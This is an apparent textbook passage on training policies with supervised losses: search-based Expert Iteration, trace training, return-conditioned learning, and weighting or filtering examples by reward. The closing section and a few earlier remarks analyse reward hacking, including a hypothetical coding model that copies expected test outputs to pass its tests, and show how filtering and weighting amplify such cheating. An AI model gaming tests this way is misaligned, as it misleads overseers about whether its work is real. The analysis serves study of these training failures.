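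In Expert Iteration, search improves the policy and the network learns to imitate the result. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this as approximate policy iteration in which each improvement looks several steps ahead instead of one. The proof for policy iteration assumes exact imitation and exact values, but in practice the network copies the search imperfectly and the value estimates contain errors. The proof also assumes a single decision-maker, whereas in self-play the opponent changes too. It therefore helps explain why Expert Iteration can work, but experiments are needed to show that it works in a particular game.

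The loop can also look further ahead than any one of its searches. Suppose a corridor has eight doors, with a reward of 3 behind the last. At each door, the player can go on or leave with a reward of 1. The search looks two doors ahead and uses a value network to estimate the value of anything further. At first, the network's estimates are all 0.

In the first round, the search finds the prize only from the last two doors. The network learns to go on at those doors and to value those positions at 3. In the second round, a search from the fifth or sixth door reaches a position that the network already values at 3. After four rounds, the network goes on at every door, even though neither the loss nor the search covers eight steps. The training data must include the later doors, however, and a player that always leaves at the first door would never collect that data. For a similar reason, AlphaZero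 adds noise to its search so that it tries moves the network would not choose.

### Tree search as regularized optimization

AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves during search was a hand-designed heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found that its visit shares approximate the solution to a standard optimization problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, y)\Big],\qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

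Here q(a) is the search's estimate of each action's value, $\pi_\theta$ is the network's policy, N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of actions. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term favors actions with high estimated values, and the second keeps the solution close to $\pi_\theta$. As the number of simulations grows, λ shrinks and the search's value estimates have more influence on the solution. Without the second term, the solution is the action with the highest estimated value, as in policy iteration.

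Suppose a network gives a quiet move a probability of 80% and a sacrifice 20%, while the search estimates their values at 0.5 and 0.7. With c = 1, λ is about 0.1 after 100 simulations, and the solution gives the sacrifice a probability of 65%. After 10,000 simulations, λ is about 0.01 and that probability rises to 96%.

Three searches of 100 simulations, with training in between, have the same effect as one search of 10,000, because each starts from what the network has learned. If the network learns the 65% exactly and the search runs another 100 simulations with the same value estimates, the sacrifice rises to 87%. A third round brings it to 96%.

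The approximation is poor when there are few simulations. Under a simplifying assumption, Grill and colleagues prove that with |A| moves and N simulations, the visit shares come within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of the exact solution. This bound is about 0.01 for two moves and 100 simulations, but 0.36 for 30 moves and 50 simulations. A move that the search never tries also gets no improved target, however good it is.

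The test used MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a version that used the exact solution did much better than standard MuZero with 5 simulations per step, but only slightly better with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training targets. A looped student depends on the search being better than the network, and a small search may give it little to learn from.

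This limits how far one-step losses can serve as a safeguard. Ruoss and colleagues thought their method, which uses a fixed teacher, was unlikely to produce a student much stronger than that teacher. A looped student has no such limit, and it gets better at earning whatever reward the search optimizes. If a scoring error gave reward only after a particular sequence of ten moves, the loop could find that sequence and train the network to play it, even though each policy update would still imitate a single move.

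### Training on the search itself

The students described so far were trained only on the results of a search. Researchers can also write out the search's steps as text and train a model to predict them one token at a time. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond A\** with A\*, an algorithm that finds shortest paths by always exploring the option with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. In their notation, "create 0 1 c1 c2" records that A\* added the maze square at (0, 1) to its options, and that this square is one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. The training text gives the complete trace, including dead ends, before the final path.

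With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, models trained only on the final paths did much worse than models trained on these traces, even though the path-only models' outputs were about a tenth as long. The trace models reproduced traces of thousands of tokens without a mistake in more than 90% of test mazes. For a trace of 3,000 tokens, this requires no more than about one error per 28,000 tokens.

Errors did not build up here because each token of a trace follows from the tokens before it. Traces provide the written-out reasoning that Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested after their path-finding experiments.

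Traces can also teach a model to recover from mistakes. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written searches for Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they used 500,000 traces, of which only 57% reached a correct solution. The model's search accuracy was still 25% higher than that of a model trained only on the best solutions, which never showed what to do after a bad choice.

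A trace model can then learn to search in fewer steps than the algorithm it copied. Lehnert and colleagues trained one on traces from a version of A\* that broke ties at random, so the model could produce several different traces for the same puzzle. They then trained it on those of its traces that were shorter than the originals and still ended in an optimal plan. The resulting model, Searchformer, optimally solved 93.7% of new puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game where a wrong push can be irreversible, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than A\*. The gain came from selecting among the model's own samples, which is itself a way to produce training targets.

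### What extra computation can do

A student trained on moves gives the same probabilities each time it runs on the same position, so it needs a separate search program to benefit from more time. In the ChessBench tournament, 400 simulations added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network. In *CHSM8*, a model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. A student trained on values can also evaluate the positions where such a search stops.

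A student trained on traces can use extra time without outside help, by writing a longer trace for a harder problem or by giving up on a bad line and returning to an earlier one. Its user can also sample several traces and check whether any reaches the goal. But the search has to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) notes that exhaustive searches can easily exceed this limit, and that Gandhi and colleagues therefore used heuristics that produced shorter traces but solved fewer problems.

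## Conditioning on the desired return

A search program works out the long-term results of an action by simulating them. Designers who have recordings of earlier attempts can simply look up what happened next. They label each recorded action with the return that followed it, train a model to predict the action from the state and the label, and then ask the trained model for the action that goes with a high return. Researchers call this **return-conditioned supervised learning**. The loss over a set of recordings is

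$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t,g_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the recording τ. This is the behavior cloning loss with one extra input, and each term still scores a single action.

Suppose we record 100 spend-or-save games by a player who picks actions at random. In about half, the first action is "spend" with the label 1, and in the rest it is "save" with the label 3. The model learns both pairings. In the first state, it saves if the user requests 3 and spends if the user requests 1. The user subtracts each reward from the request after it arrives. Saving gives no reward, so the request is still 3 in the second state, where the model collects.

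### From commands to transformers

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) treated desired rewards as commands, such as to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time. Any stretch of past experience is an example of how to obey the command to get the reward that was actually obtained. A recording of 1,000 steps contains about half a million stretches, and each is a training example. The learner also gathers its own data by acting on ambitious commands, such as to get twice the highest reward so far. It then trains on whatever happened, so its targets are looped.

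*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) trained a transformer on fixed recordings, processing recent returns, states and actions as if they were text. On nine datasets of simulated walking robots, the transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Plain cloning averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that estimates action values from recordings, averaged 63.9.

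Another of their tests shows more directly what the label does. In Key-to-Door, a player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in the third room only if they picked up the key. Chen and colleagues collected recordings of random play, which succeeded 3.1% of the time:

| Random recordings | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
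| 1,000 | 71.8% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 1.6% | 13.3% |

Decision Transformer and the behavior-cloning model trained on the same recorded actions with a one-step loss, but only Decision Transformer had return labels. The return label for picking up the key depends on an event two rooms later.

CQL has to pass information about the door back through the intermediate steps, while a return label provides it directly. In a hopping-robot task, when Chen and colleagues moved all the reward to the end of each episode, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3.

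The transformer itself may matter less. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found that a simple two-layer network was competitive with more complicated methods in every group of tasks they tried. Performance depended on the network's size, perhaps because it has to represent poor policies as well as good ones, and on the choice of label. In mazes, they used the location of the goal instead of a return. Their method was comparatively weak on recordings of random behavior. The loss on held-out recordings did not reliably predict which model would perform best when acting.

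### What a request infers

With unlimited data and a large enough model, training leads to the action probabilities found in the recordings. Let β be the policy that produced the recordings. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{P(a,g\mid s)}{P(g\mid s)}=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

The trained model gives each action its probability in the recordings, multiplied by a correction. The correction is the fraction of times the return g followed that action, divided by the fraction of times g followed any action, so it is above 1 if g followed that action more often than average. In the spend-or-save recordings, half of the first actions are saving. A return of 3 always follows saving and follows half of all first actions, so when asked for a return of 3, the model saves with probability 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1.

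This calculation infers which action probably came before a given result. A player who wants a high return instead needs the action with the best average result, which can be very different. For example, everyone who has won the lottery bought a ticket, but ticket buyers lose money on average.

Suppose a player can choose "safe", which always returns 5, or "risky", which returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The recordings contain equal numbers of each choice. Only the risky choice can return 10, so conditioning on a return of 10 gives it a probability of 1. The model therefore always takes the risk when the user requests 10, and gets an average return of 1 when it could have had 5. More data would not help, because the model already predicts correctly which choice precedes a return of 10.

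A user who knew the payoffs could request 5 and get it. But Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe a game in which no request makes the model play optimally. In a version with illustrative numbers, action A gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and action B does so with probability 0.1, but the recorded player chose A only 10% of the time. Wins with A are therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all recorded games, and wins with B are also 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. A model asked for 1 picks A half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing A would average 0.9. The only other possible request is 0, which makes the model choose B nearly always.

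### When the method finds good policies

The random players who succeeded in Key-to-Door were also lucky, but their luck was in choosing the right actions, so anyone who repeats those actions gets the same result. Repeating a winning bet does not guarantee another win, because the outcome depends on chance even when the choice is the same.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turn this distinction into a theorem with three conditions:

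1. **Coverage.** From every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recordings have the requested return.
2. **Near-determinism.** At each step, the environment departs from a fixed rule for the next state and reward with probability at most ε.
3. **Consistency.** After each step, the new request equals the old request minus the reward just received.

If each reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, then with unlimited data

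$$\text{requested return}-\text{average return achieved}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the model achieves the return it is conditioned on, so conditioning on the best possible return produces an optimal policy.

The reason is a cancellation. In a deterministic environment, the probability of getting g after an action equals the probability of getting the remaining request from the next state. The top of each step's correction therefore cancels the bottom of the next one. Multiplying the steps together leaves

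$$P(a_1,\dots,a_H)=\frac{\beta(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots\beta(a_H\mid s_H)}{P(g\mid s_1)}$$

for action sequences that earn exactly g, and zero for all others. A series of one-step predictions has then selected whole plans by their total return.

A small amount of randomness can matter a lot when high returns are rare. With 10 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the bound on the shortfall is about 1 if 1% of the recordings have the requested return. If only one recording in 10,000 does, the bound is about 100, which is too loose to be useful because the largest possible return is 10.

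Rare returns cause problems even in a deterministic environment. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the first choice leads to one of two rooms. Each press of the right button earns a reward of 1 in the good room and 0.5 in the poor room, but the recorded player presses it only 10% of the time in the good room and half of the time in the poor one. A return of 3 takes three correct presses in the good room or six in the poor room, with probabilities proportional to 0.1³ and 0.5⁶. A model asked for a return of 3 is therefore about 16 times as likely to enter the poor room as the good one. It would favor the good room only if asked for a return too high to reach in the poor room, and in a 20-step game, fewer than one recording in 10 billion would have such a return.

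A method that estimates action values avoids this problem because it needs examples of each button being pressed in each room, not a complete recording of good play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the difference in a simulation of a point moving around a plane. The reward was 1 per step in the goal region and −1 per step in a ring around it, and the recordings came from a random walk. Most walks that reached the goal had also spent a long time in the ring, so their returns were low. Neither return-conditioned method learned to earn a positive return. Both did much better when the reward rose gradually toward the goal, which made the returns more informative about the goal's location.

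### Combining parts of different recordings

Suppose half of the recordings start at home. In these, the traveler walks to the park or the station with equal probability, boards the wrong train if they reach the station, and always gets a return of 0. The other half start at the station, where the traveler boards the right train and gets a return of 1. The best plan from home is to walk to the station and board the right train, but the recordings only show these two steps in separate trips.

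A learner that estimates action values can find the plan. The second group of recordings shows that the right train is worth 1, so reaching the station is worth 1, and so is walking there from home. Return labels do not connect the recordings in this way, because walking from home to the station always has the label 0, the return those travelers went on to earn. A request for 1 at home matches no recording. Even if the user asks for 0 at home and then switches to 1 at the station, the model goes to the station only half the time. A model that also reads the earlier part of the trip, as Decision Transformer does, has a further problem, because everyone in its data who came from home boarded the wrong train.

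This example follows one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who also tested the problem, known as **trajectory stitching**, in their point simulation. One set of recordings led from the start toward the top of the map, and another led from the left side to the goal. The simple RvS network did almost as well as methods based on action values, while Decision Transformer failed completely. The simple network succeeded by following the most common behavior until it reached states from which other recordings led to the goal. Adding recordings that went from the start in another direction made it fail too, and one of the two value-based methods also did poorly.

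Emmons and colleagues reported that their method beat every value-based method they tested on AntMaze, a set of robot mazes meant to test this ability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the opposite on the same mazes. The two groups used different labels, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Emmons and colleagues gave their model the goal's location, which assumes that the designer knows how the reward works, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave theirs only returns.

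Researchers were still working on these problems in 2025 and 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls trajectory stitching "the central limitation" of the approach and covers variants designed to address it, such as QDT and Elastic DT. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) seeks better guarantees. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method by applying the Bayes formula to several kinds of return at once, so that a user can request a particular level of each.

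### Conditioning on expected returns

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, worked out which requests a model can meet reliably in a random environment. They allow the label I to be anything computed from a recording, such as its return, its final state or a group that it belongs to. A request for I = z is reliable exactly when

$$P(s_t\mid \text{earlier states and actions})=P(s_t\mid \text{earlier states and actions},\,I=z)$$

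The label must not reveal how the environment's random events will turn out. In the gamble, a return of 10 does reveal this. Risky bets win 10% of the time overall, but they win every time in the recordings with a return of 10, which makes risky betting look like expert play.

Paster and colleagues repair this by replacing the return that a recording achieved with the average return of similar recordings. Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

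1. One neural network sorts the recordings into groups, while a second network tries to predict the next state from the history and the group.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each group.
3. A policy trains on the usual one-step loss, with these averages as labels.

The grouping network in the first stage minimizes

$$-c_1\log p(a_t\mid s_t,I)+c_2\log p(s_{t+1}\mid \text{history},I)$$

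where the constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance between two aims. The first term rewards groups that help to predict the player's actions. The second penalizes groups that help to predict what the environment does.

In the gamble, the best grouping puts safe choices in one group, with an average payoff of 5, and risky choices in another, with an average of 1. No recording is then labeled 10, and a request for 5 selects the safe choice. Putting all recordings in one group would reveal nothing about the player's actions, and separating winning bets from losing ones would reveal the payoffs.

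Paster and colleagues tested this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player earns a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Decision Transformer succeeded in 57% of games at its best setting, CQL in 70% and ESPER in 81%. Training Decision Transformer on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve its results. Paster and colleagues note that most standard benchmarks are close to deterministic, which hides the problem.

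ESPER needs a good model of the environment, its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs may find different groups. Averaging also does not help the traveler at the station, because every trip that starts at home still has an average return of 0.

Schmidhuber had already suggested labels based on expected rewards in 2019. When only the rewards are random, the learner can keep a running average for each action in each state. When the next state is also random, he proposed estimating the expected return with dynamic programming, which works backward from later states to earlier ones. He acknowledged that this adopts central parts of traditional RL. If the labels were optimal action values, walking from home to the station would be labeled 1, and the traveler's problem would disappear too. The policy's loss would still cover one step, but making the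 labels would require solving the long-horizon problem, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (*Shaking the foundations*, 2021) trace the same kind of mistake to models that treat their own actions as evidence about hidden facts. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The recordings come from an expert who knows where the prize is, so every box opened in them contains a prize.

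A model trained on these recordings has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half of the time, as with the clone of an expert with private information. But after picking box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because an expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize were there. The true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error **self-delusion**.

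To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is. If θ is the position of the prize and a is the box opened,

$$P(\theta\mid a)=1\ \text{when}\ \theta=a,\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)=\tfrac12$$

The first expression applies when an informed expert chose the box, and the second when the model chose it. The model can still learn from the box's contents.

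Over many steps, self-delusion can prevent a model from correcting a mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert usually knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any other given machine, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss.

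In one simulated run, an imitator of this kind played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Imitators that treated their actions as interventions tried more machines and tended to settle on the best one. The published comparison has only three runs of each kind, but the calculation above explains the difference.

Language models can have the same problem, since they predict each token from text that includes what they have already written. If a model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it may then treat that guess as information about the menu.

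Ortega and colleagues argue that requesting a return has a similar effect. The user chooses the request, but the model treats it as a fact about how the episode turned out. In the gamble, requesting 10 amounts to telling the model that the risky bet will win.

Training can remove the delusion if an informed expert labels the situations that the model reaches, as in DAgger. DAgger usually becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, but here the expert's labels remain necessary however good the model is. Ortega and colleagues considered removing the delusion with recordings alone an open problem. They expected the delusion to have a negligible effect where observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

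### Requests beyond the data

If no recording from a state has the requested return, the Bayes formula divides zero by zero. A neural network will still produce an action, but the training data do not determine which one, because the loss was never computed on that request in that state. In the spend-or-save game, a model asked for 5 might save because high requests were paired with saving in training, or it might do something else.

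The network sometimes extrapolates usefully. On the Atari game Seaquest, Decision Transformer scored higher than any recorded episode when conditioned on a return above the best in its data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found no such benefit in their controlled tests, where the simple network mostly fell back on the most common behavior when given an impossible target. Schmidhuber's method can handle unrealistic targets because the learner tries them out and then relabels each attempt with the return it actually got, a correction that is unavailable to a model trained on fixed recordings.

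The method also reproduces whatever behavior earned the recorded returns. A recorded player may have exploited a scoring error through a series of moves, as a search loop might. If so, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem implies that in a deterministic game, an ideal model asked for the same score will repeat such a series, unless the recordings also show a way to get that score without the error. With fixed recordings, a user can at least look for suspiciously high returns before training. In Schmidhuber's loop, the requested returns keep rising, and the learner may find new exploits and train on them.

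## Weighting and filtering examples by how well they turned out

The previous section used the return as an input to the model, but it can also set how much each example counts in the loss. In the first section, a designer kept only the spend-or-save games with a return above 2, which gave those games a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Weights can also increase gradually with the return. One common choice comes from asking how far a learner should move from the policy that produced the recordings.

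### The best policy near a base policy

Let μ be the base policy that produced the recordings, and let Q(a) be the value of each action in some state. We want a new policy π that earns a high value without moving too far from μ, so we maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

The KL term is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the price of diverging. To find the maximum, define

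$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\mu(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\mu(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = β log(π\*(a)/μ(a)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, μ cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on π. Since KL is never negative, the best policy is π\* itself.

In the spend-or-save game with γ = 1, a random base policy and β = 1 give a 0.88 probability of saving, the same as sampling from the exponentiated scores gave in the second section. Setting β = 10 penalizes departures from the base policy more heavily, so the probability is only 0.55. An action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it is.

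### Fitting that policy with a log loss

A designer usually has samples from μ, not a table of values for every state. A student can still learn π\* by minimizing the cross-entropy −Σ π\*(a) log π(a). Writing π\* out turns this sum into an average over the base policy's own actions:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z}\,\log\pi(a)\right]$$

This is the behavior cloning loss with a weight on each example. Within one state, we can replace Q(a) with the **advantage** A(a) = Q(a) − V, where V is the base policy's average return from that state, because subtracting V rescales every weight by the same factor. In 100 random spend-or-save games, V is about 2, so saving has an advantage of 1 and a weight of 2.72, while spending has an advantage of −1 and a weight of 0.37. The student that minimizes the weighted loss saves with probability 0.88, which matches the formula.

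Peters and Schaal (2007) derived a loss of this kind in a different way in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. They turned rewards into positive weights and applied expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between computing weights and fitting a model to the weighted data. Their simulated robot arms learned to follow set paths, and after about two hours of training, a three-joint arm's commands were almost identical to the mathematically optimal ones. The reward for each motor command depended only on that command and the arm's current state, so the task required no foresight. The same kind of loss can account for later rewards if the weight uses the return that followed an action instead of its immediate reward.

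Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, made that version practical with two supervised steps per round:

1. The current policy plays some episodes, which join a store of earlier ones, and a network learns to predict the return from each state.
2. The policy trains on the stored actions with the log loss weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the return minus the network's prediction.

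Subtracting the prediction matters little for a single state, but it matters a lot when one network has to handle many. Suppose the two actions in one state return 10 and 11, while those in another return 0 and 1. With β = 1 and raw returns, the weights are about 22,000 and 60,000 in the first state and 1 and 2.7 in the second, so the second state has almost no effect on training. With advantages, the weights are 0.61 and 1.65 in both states. Peng and colleagues found this subtraction crucial in their experiments, where the method was competitive with established RL algorithms. They also capped the weights, because a few very large ones could destabilize training.

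The derivation assumes that Q is an average return, so weighting each example by its own observed return can make the student favor worse actions. Take the previous section's choice between a safe 5 and a 10% chance of 10. With β = 1 and weights based on the true averages, the student plays safe 98% of the time. With weights based on observed returns, each rare win has a weight of e¹⁰ and the student gambles 94% of the time. A larger β reduces this problem, as does using a network to estimate each action's average return.

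### When the supervised gradient is the RL gradient

Designers can also weight the log loss by the return itself, without the exponential. The expected return of a policy is the sum over trajectories of P(τ)R(τ). The gradient of P is P times the gradient of log P, and only the actions' log-probabilities in log P depend on the policy. This gives

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

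RL researchers call this the **policy gradient**, and **REINFORCE** is the algorithm that estimates it from sampled episodes. Suppose the learner plays some fresh episodes, treats their returns as fixed numbers, and takes the gradient of the log loss weighted by those returns. The expected value of that gradient is the negative of the policy gradient. Since training subtracts the gradient of a loss and adds the gradient of an objective, the two updates are the same.

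We can check this in the spend-or-save game. Let θ be the log-odds of saving, starting at 0. A small increase in θ raises the probability of saving by a quarter as much, and saving earns 2 more than spending, so the slope of the expected return is 0.5. On the supervised side, a game where the player saves contributes 3 × 0.5 and one where the player spends contributes 1 × (−0.5), which also average 0.5.

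A loss can therefore have the form of supervised learning, with one log-probability per recorded action, and still push the policy toward a distant reward exactly as RL does, because the weight on each log-probability includes the credit for later events.

The equality holds only while the data are fresh. If a learner keeps fitting the same 100 games, its chance of saving stops rising at 75%, because the games in which the player saved hold three quarters of the total weight. The chance keeps rising toward 100% if the learner plays new games after each small update.

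### The effect of repetition

The same difference appears with exponential weights. Suppose two actions have values of +1 and −1, β is 1 and the base policy picks each half of the time. One exact round of weighting gives the better action a probability of 0.88. If this policy becomes the base for the next round, the probability rises to 0.98, and a third round brings it to 0.998. After k rounds, the policy is

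$$\pi_k(a)\propto\mu(a)\,e^{k\,Q(a)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at β = 1 therefore do the same as one round at β = 1/3. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. If every round measured the penalty from the original policy, the probability would stay at 0.88.

In longer tasks, the values change between rounds as well. Suppose the second state of the spend-or-save game offers a choice between collecting the 3 and dropping it, and the base policy collects only 20% of the time. Saving is then worth 0.6 under this policy, less than the 1 from spending. With β = 1, the first round lowers the probability of saving from 50% to 40%, but it also raises the probability of collecting to 83%. Saving is now worth 2.5, and the second and third rounds raise its probability to 75% and 96%. A single round would have left the student less likely to save than the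 base policy, because the weights depend on how the old policy would have continued after each action.

### Training only on successes

Filtering is weighting with every weight set to 0 or 1. A student that fits the kept attempts exactly is the base policy conditioned on success. A return-conditioned model would produce the same policy if users could only request "success".

Several methods for language models work this way. STaR, an early one, has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats. ReST-EM likewise alternates between sampling attempts, keeping only those that pass a check, and fine-tuning on them. In **rejection-sampling fine-tuning**, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, developers generate several answers to each prompt, rank them with a reward model (a network trained to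 score answers), and fine-tune the starting model on the best ones. Expert Iteration also trains a model on improved versions of its own play, but it uses search to produce them.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such training relates to RL. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy that produced the attempts, and let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The student's expected return is an average over the old attempts, each multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the student to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For any positive number x, x ≥ 1 + log x. Applying this to the ratio gives

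$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau)\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]+\text{constant}$$

Failed attempts contribute nothing to the right-hand side, so maximizing it is the same as fine-tuning on the successes. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The two sides are equal when the student matches $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the gap generally widens as the student moves away from it.

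Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left one gives a reward of 1 half the time. A player who pulls them at random gets twice as many successes on the right, so the fine-tuned student pulls right two thirds of the time and averages 5/6. Always pulling right would average 1. If the student pulls right 99% of the time, its true average is 0.995, but the bound falls to about 0.11 because it penalizes the student for giving up successes on the left. The filter has removed the failures that would show the left lever is worse.

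Repeating the process with new attempts recovers that information slowly, and the right lever's share rises from 67% to 80% and then 89%. Qin and Springenberg instead multiply each kept example by q(τ)/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$(τ), where q follows the student's own policy during training. This makes old data count roughly as if the current student had produced it, and it leads to the best policy in the lever game. These ratios can become extreme in long texts, so the method limits them.

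They tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, with about 1,000 curated reasoning traces that another model had written. The scores are percentages on tests of competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
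| Ordinary, with forced extra thinking at test time | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point gain is three more problems solved. The theory also fits this experiment only loosely, because Qin and Springenberg had no access to the probabilities of the model that wrote the traces and used the starting model as the reference instead.

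In simulated robot control, where the return of every recording was known, filtering produced much of the improvement over cloning everything. On mixed-quality recordings of a hopping robot, cloning everything scored 18.1 and cloning the best 10% scored 75.9. Sampling better recordings more often and adding importance weights raised this to 85.0, while CQL, the value-based method from the previous section, scored 95.0. In a simple AntMaze task, the filtered and weighted methods scored at most 63.1, against 87.6 for the best value-based method. Filtering can only select whole recordings, which may explain part of that gap.

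Later papers changed the weights again. According to *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), even plain fine-tuning on demonstrations is a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, divided by the model's probability of doing so. Demonstrations with very low probability under the model therefore get huge weights. The paper proposes multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. Zhu et al., in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that this reweighting lets the model drift until training becomes unstable, and they add a light KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran Qin and Springenberg's method as a baseline and found that its own method, which trained in a similar way, ended up ahead. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) ties the size of each update to the model's own success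 rate. These are mostly comparisons by the inventors of competing methods, so they do not settle which weighting is best.

### Which grading errors selection passes on

Suppose a coding model opens its test file, copies the expected outputs and writes a program that prints them. The program passes the tests, so the filter keeps the attempt. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every step in the attempt, including opening the test file, which gets no reward by itself. The model's strategy is an example of **multi-step reward hacking**, an undesired strategy that gets high reward only when several steps work together.

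How much cheating the student learns depends on the kind of grading error. If a fixed grader gives full marks to both honest and cheating answers, filtering keeps their ratio. Suppose a base model answers a prompt honestly and correctly 40% of the time, cheats successfully 4% of the time and fails otherwise. An exact filtering pass removes the failures, so the model then cheats 9% of the time, still once for every ten honest answers. Further rounds with the same grader change nothing. On a hard prompt where the model is honest and correct 0.1% of the time and cheats successfully 1% of the time, the same pass raises cheating to 91% of answers.

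Repeated rounds of weighting make cheating more common when the grader scores it above honest work. Suppose honest answers score 1, cheats score 2 and β is 1. Each round of exponential weighting then multiplies the odds of cheating by e. A model that starts with one cheat per ten honest answers has about 2.7 per ten after one round, 7.4 after two and 20 after three. Biases toward a style grow in the same way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a scorer that scores long answers slightly higher, where repeated fine-tuning on the top outputs could make the model constantly verbose.

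The fixed ratio holds at the exact optimum, but real training can depart from it because one network serves all prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a very small transformer that learned 64 multiplication problems. Their grader accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer. They kept the number of wrong answers constant and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

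RL reduced the share of accepted wrong answers to 2.5% when every problem had its own, but when all the problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16%, which was indistinguishable from its starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, the share for the common wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Because the problems share a network, each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely on the others, while each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

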